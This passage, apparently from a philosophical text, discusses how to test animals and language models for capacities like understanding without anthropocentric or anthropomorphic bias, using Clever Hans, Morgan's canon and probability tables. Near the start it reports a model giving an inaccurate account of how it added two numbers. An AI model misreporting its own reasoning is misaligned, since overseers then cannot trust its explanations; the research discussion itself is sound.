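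A trained system could well tell a story about becoming fascinated by a problem without having lived it. Scientists' memoirs and Nobel lectures are full of such stories, and a language model could write another on request. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, reports that when researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, rather than the separate processes it had actually used.

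People also give false accounts of their own choices. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. They had still made a choice, so a false explanation of a choice doesn't prove that they made no real choice.

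Of the two things Altman's machine would have to do, solving quantum gravity is much harder to fake, because nobody has an answer it could have copied. But the solution alone wouldn't show who had chosen the problem. The developers might have rewarded the model for working on fundamental physics, or a user might have suggested the problem the week before. To check the machine's account of why it chose the problem, investigators would need its training records and a log of what it had tried and rejected. They could also give copies of the model evidence that the problem was less promising than it had seemed, and see whether the copies switched to something else. If the copies carried on and still gave the same reasons, those reasons probably had little to do with the choice.

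It is also easier to test whether a system chooses its own problems with something simpler than quantum gravity. A five-year-old who decides to dig a hole to Australia has chosen a project and can say why. Stefan Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs, using six models, in which AI agents were given no task. Some agents produced projects, while others investigated how they worked or wrote about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, which suggests that their training had largely settled what they would take up. Upbringing shapes people's interests too, but people can come to question those interests. If one of Szeider's agents had dropped a project because it found a good reason to, it would have shown a similar ability.

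## How to test without assuming the human case

Psychologists designed the Torrance tests for students and the task with Sally's marble for children. Researchers have since given the Torrance tests to GPT-4 and adapted the marble task for apes. Using human tests this way can lead to anthropocentric bias, which is holding non-human minds to human standards without a reason. It can also lead to anthropomorphic bias, which is crediting them with human capacities without enough evidence.

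### Three places where a test can favour humans

A test can favour humans through the choice of capacity, the definition of that capacity or the way researchers measure it.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) gives an example of a biased choice of measure. People who ask which species is most successful usually compare technology, culture and effects on the environment, all products of human intelligence. The paper suggests comparing how long each lineage has lasted, which doesn't depend on having a mind. Horseshoe crabs do much better than humans by this measure, since very similar animals lived over 400 million years ago and our species is only about 300,000 years old.

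A neutral measure isn't necessarily a relevant one. Survival is a neutral measure, for example, but few people would say a horseshoe crab has a stronger claim to life because its lineage is older. Understanding and creativity may well matter more than survival, but anyone who makes them conditions of personhood needs a better reason than that humans are good at them.

Definitions can exclude non-humans too. Large language models write grammatical sentences and often agree with people about which sentences are acceptable. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) note that many linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition would still deny that the models have real competence in syntax, because they are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. If competence requires the mental machinery that these linguists attribute to humans, nothing a model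 writes could show that it is competent. Linguists can define the human language faculty by how it works in humans, but then a model's lack of that faculty is no evidence about how well the model handles grammar.

The mirror test for self-recognition shows how bias can affect measurement. Researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal might recognise itself but have no interest in removing the mark. In 2006 researchers gave this test to Happy, the elephant in the New York case, and to two other elephants at the Bronx Zoo. Happy repeatedly touched the mark on her head with her trunk, but the other two didn't touch theirs. Elephants throw mud and dust over themselves, so the other two may not have cared about the paint.

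### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, as Chomsky did in 1965, to avoid mistaking a bad measurement for a missing capacity. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. Most English speakers stumble over "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away" because it overloads their memory, although they know all the grammar it uses.

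Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard for success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions, where nothing irrelevant interferes and it can't succeed by luck. The two can differ, as when a student without the competence does well by cheating, or a competent student panics and does badly.

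Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about where they will land. This may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported things fall. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that babies know about gravity all along. They might have stared only because floating objects are unusual, but the dropped toys clearly aren't good evidence that babies don't know about gravity.

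A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that live with people don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. So in the 1970s researchers placed a young chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but far fewer signs than children with similar experience, and he never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, although Nim was only one chimpanzee.

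### When a failure has another cause

Millière and Rathkopf describe two mistakes people make about language models. One is to treat a failure as proof that the model lacks the capacity being tested, when something else (an auxiliary factor) may have caused the failure.

A dispute about nested grammar shows how easily this can happen. In "The keys that the man beside the doors holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the words in between. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no examples.

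Andrew Lampinen then put a few examples in the models' prompts. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of nesting than the people had faced. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

A handful of example sentences could hardly have taught the models the grammar, and if they could, people might have learned it from their training too. The result removes this reason for thinking that models can't process nested sentences, though it doesn't show that they process them the way people do.

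The form of a question can also hide a capacity. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability. The models often did better on the probability measure, which didn't require them to answer a question about grammar. Similarly, a four-year-old who always uses "has" correctly might not be able to say which sentence is grammatical.

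A model may also need more computation to reach the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf gave one model a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few internal steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more steps, it switched to "glow sticks" without further training.

Some strange errors occur partly because a system can give only certain answers. Some image-recognition programs, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle. When Firestone and a colleague restricted people's choices in a similar way, people agreed with the programs more often than they would have by chance.

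Auxiliary factors could be used to excuse any failure, much as Deutsch could blame culture whenever a person failed to explain something. Anyone who proposes such a factor should therefore remove it and see whether performance improves. Firestone describes a failure that unfair conditions don't seem to explain. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor vision didn't explain this, and neither did a restricted set of labels, since the task required only "same" or "different" as answers. The networks probably lacked the capacity to judge whether shapes were the same.

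### When a machine succeeds in an unfamiliar way

The other mistake is to deny that a model has a capacity because it solves the task differently from humans. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. The network that learned to add by turning numbers into angles is a counterexample. No child adds that way, but the network's rule worked on sums that weren't in its training data.

One objection is that humans are the only beings we know for certain to think in language, and language models learned from human text, so human thinking is the natural standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point. Researchers can begin by looking for abilities like ours, as long as they don't require every feature of the human versions. For example, if someone makes living brain tissue part of the definition of understanding, no experiment could show that a computer understands.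 Searle could reply that he has an independent argument against understanding in computers, but then his conclusion depends on that argument and not on how computers do in tests.

When a machine does a task differently from people, the difference can still help researchers predict where the machine will go wrong. If a picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, but many image-recognition networks respond to the texture and call it an elephant. This difference depends on the training pictures. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, the networks began to use shape.

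### Comparison with an ideal human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging non-humans against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner, 2021) finds this mistake in several common criticisms of neural networks.

Critics say the networks need far too much training. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics add that a person can learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than we tend to suppose. An adult who learns a new character at a glance has already spent years looking at other characters. This reply weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it, because Lee had no experience comparable to another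 hundred million games of Go.

Critics also call neural networks black boxes because nobody can explain their decisions. Buckner answers that human decisions are opaque too. For example, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings praised the quality of the pair on the right, but had no idea why they had chosen it.

Researchers can check whether a standard is too high by applying it to people whose minds nobody doubts. Firestone's example is Brain-Score, which rates programs by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, and so count as not very brain-like "despite having a real human brain".

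The human standard can also be too low. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors were replying to strangers online, presumably in their spare time, so the study is weak evidence about how ChatGPT compares with a doctor who is trying hard.

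### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

We can just as easily credit a non-human with too much. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans. When someone asked Hans for the sum of two numbers, he tapped out the answer with his hoof. He did this even when von Osten was away, and a committee that investigated in 1904 found no trickery.

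The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans was nearly always right when he could see someone who knew the answer, and usually wrong when he couldn't. Without realizing it, questioners tended to lean forward slightly to watch the hoof and straighten up a little when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst later played the part of the horse, and by watching people's heads he could often tap out a number they were only thinking of.

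Hans could read human movements remarkably well, but there was no good evidence that he could add. Herbert Terrace, who led the Nim project, at first believed that Nim was making sentences, but then found from video recordings that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made. People can also mislead themselves about a chatbot by rewording a question until the answer is right, because the final wording may contain much of the answer.

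### Morgan's canon and its critics

Morgan's canon, which Dennett applied to Peter Ashley's dog, is a rule against such overgenerous interpretations. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

Morgan watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head through the railings to look out, and one day he happened to do it under the latch and lifted it. He took nearly three weeks to learn to go straight to the right place. A visitor who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches.

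The canon is convincing here because Morgan knew how Tony had learned the trick, but it is harder to defend as a general rule. It isn't obvious which faculties are lower. An animal might solve a hundred problems by remembering a hundred separate solutions or by grasping one simple principle, and either could seem more impressive. The canon may also favour the wrong explanation when the animal is a close relative of ours. If a chimpanzee and a human behave alike in the same situation, it may be simpler to suppose that similar minds cause the behaviour than that evolution produced two different causes of it.

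People also tend to apply the canon only to animals. Habit would explain most of what a commuter does on her way to work, but nobody concludes that she doesn't understand trains. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to see human-like capacities in animals that have them "anthropodenial".

Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that people have misread Morgan's canon as a ban on mental explanations wherever a simpler one is available. On Curry's reading, Morgan only wanted researchers not to accept an interpretation by default. This is good advice, but it should apply to simple explanations too. Before concluding that an animal acted from habit, researchers should have some evidence that it had the chance to form the habit, as Morgan had for his dog Tony.

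In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner calls the canon a "purported corrective" for anthropomorphic bias. The canon can't correct an exaggerated view of humans, because it only restricts how we interpret animals.

### Systems that learned from human text

Large language models can reproduce the outward signs of a capacity because they learned from text in which people display it. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Little Red Riding Hood, who doesn't know that a wolf has taken her grandmother's place. The story contains both a false-belief problem and its answer. A model trained on thousands of such stories may have learned to work out what people believe, or learned how such stories usually go.

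Researchers can separate these possibilities with a story that looks like a standard false-belief problem, except that the main character knows the truth. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models sometimes still answer as if the character were mistaken. In those cases, the models have apparently recognised the type of story without tracking what the character knows.

A code-breaking task exposed a similar shortcut. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps are the same either way, so GPT-4 was probably relying partly on which sentences are likely. Newer reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

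Familiarity with a chatbot may also affect how people judge it. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of whether people in the United States think ChatGPT has experiences. Van Duijn and colleagues report that a majority attributed some degree of experience to it. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, emphasise that about a third attributed none, and that most people rated it below "somewhat an experience". People who used ChatGPT more attributed more experience to it. They may have noticed something others had missed, or they may just have grown used to talking to it as if it were a person.

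### How much a failed test proves

The value of a test depends on how often it misses a capacity that is present and how often it seems to find one that is absent. Suppose that a test detects a capacity in 60 per cent of the animals that have it, and that 5 per cent of the animals that lack it pass anyway. Suppose too that before the test, an animal is as likely to have the capacity as not. The results for 200 such animals would, on average, be:

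| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 animals with the capacity | 60 | 40 |
| 100 animals without it | 5 | 95 |

Of the 135 animals that fail, 40 have the capacity. The probability that an animal has it despite failing is therefore

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

A failure lowers the probability that the animal has the capacity from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent, which is far from showing that the capacity is absent. A pass is much stronger evidence. It raises the probability to about 92 per cent, because 60 of the 65 animals that pass have the capacity.

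If an animal also failed a second, equally good test, the probability would fall to about 15 per cent, provided the two failures had unrelated causes. If both tests required good eyesight and the animal saw badly, the second failure would barely lower the probability.

A test's detection rate may also vary between species. If a test that works well for humans detected the capacity in only 20 per cent of the dogs that had it, a dog that failed would still have about a 46 per cent chance of having it. For language models, the bigger worry is false passes. If half the models without the capacity could pass by recalling answers from their training, a pass would raise the probability that a model has the capacity from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent.

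### A procedure for fairer tests

Researchers can reduce the risk of both kinds of bias by taking these steps:

1. Write down in advance which results would count for the capacity and which would count against it. Otherwise an enthusiast can explain away every failure, and a sceptic can decide after a success that the task was too easy.
2. Give the same test to varied humans, including young children and people who can't speak, to see whom it would exclude.
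3. Give all subjects equivalent instructions and practice, and make sure that each has a reason to try.
4. Rule out copied answers. Use new problems, find out what each subject has seen before, and change details so that a memorised answer would be wrong.
5. Judge blind. Whoever handles an animal shouldn't know the right answer, and whoever scores the results shouldn't know which subject produced them.
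6. Combine the behaviour with evidence about the mechanism that produced it.

Test conditions can be equivalent without being identical. Firestone notes that psychologists who study how subjects learn from rewards may give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults. Meertens and colleagues similarly argue that one task is unlikely to be fair to both a crow and an octopus, because their bodies and social lives are so different, so researchers should compare abilities that can show up in several tasks. To test whether a subject can adjust when a familiar method stops working, they could block a crow's usual way into a box, give an octopus a jar with a new lid, and give a language model a program with a broken command.

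But if each subject has its own task, a researcher can give a favourite an easy one. The researcher can partly prevent this by defining the ability and the scoring first, then letting someone else choose the tasks. The researcher also has to say whether the test is of a whole system or one of its parts. For example, Meertens and colleagues note that a swarm of drones may be able to do things that no single drone can. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because of the same choice between a part and the whole.

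For the last step, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests building a system that clearly lacks the capacity and seeing whether it can produce the same outputs. If it can, those outputs alone are not good evidence that another system has the capacity. This result doesn't show that the other system lacks it, so researchers still need to examine how that system works internally.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study that looked for representations of false beliefs in two fairly small language models. Using probes, the researchers could read what a character believed separately from what was true in the story. When they altered the activity that represented beliefs, the models' answers changed, even on some tasks other than the one used to train the probes. Another study found that models' representations of other people's beliefs changed with differences in wording that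 shouldn't have mattered. Together the studies suggest that such models keep track of beliefs, but not reliably.

This kind of evidence is hard to get for the largest models, because usually only their developers can examine and change their internal activity. It is even harder to get for animals.

### Which capacity matters

The procedure can't show that the capacity it measures matters morally. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) discusses a study that asked 296 people in the United States to choose between saving a human and saving a chimpanzee in hypothetical dilemmas. They consistently favoured the human, even when the chimpanzee had the greater cognitive capacity. When both individuals were the same species, people only weakly favoured the one with the greater capacity. Better evidence about chimpanzees' understanding would therefore probably not have changed many of the participants' choices.

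The language models in *Speciesism in AI* favored neither the human nor the chimpanzee when the two had equal capacities. The models learned from human writing, and developers trained them further to give acceptable answers, so this result isn't independent support for treating the two equally.

The people in the survey may have been prejudiced in favour of their own species, as Singer would say, or they may have been right that something other than cognitive capacity matters. If a chimpanzee outscored a newborn on a fair test of understanding, Singer and Chappell could both accept the result and still disagree about which it would be worse to kill.
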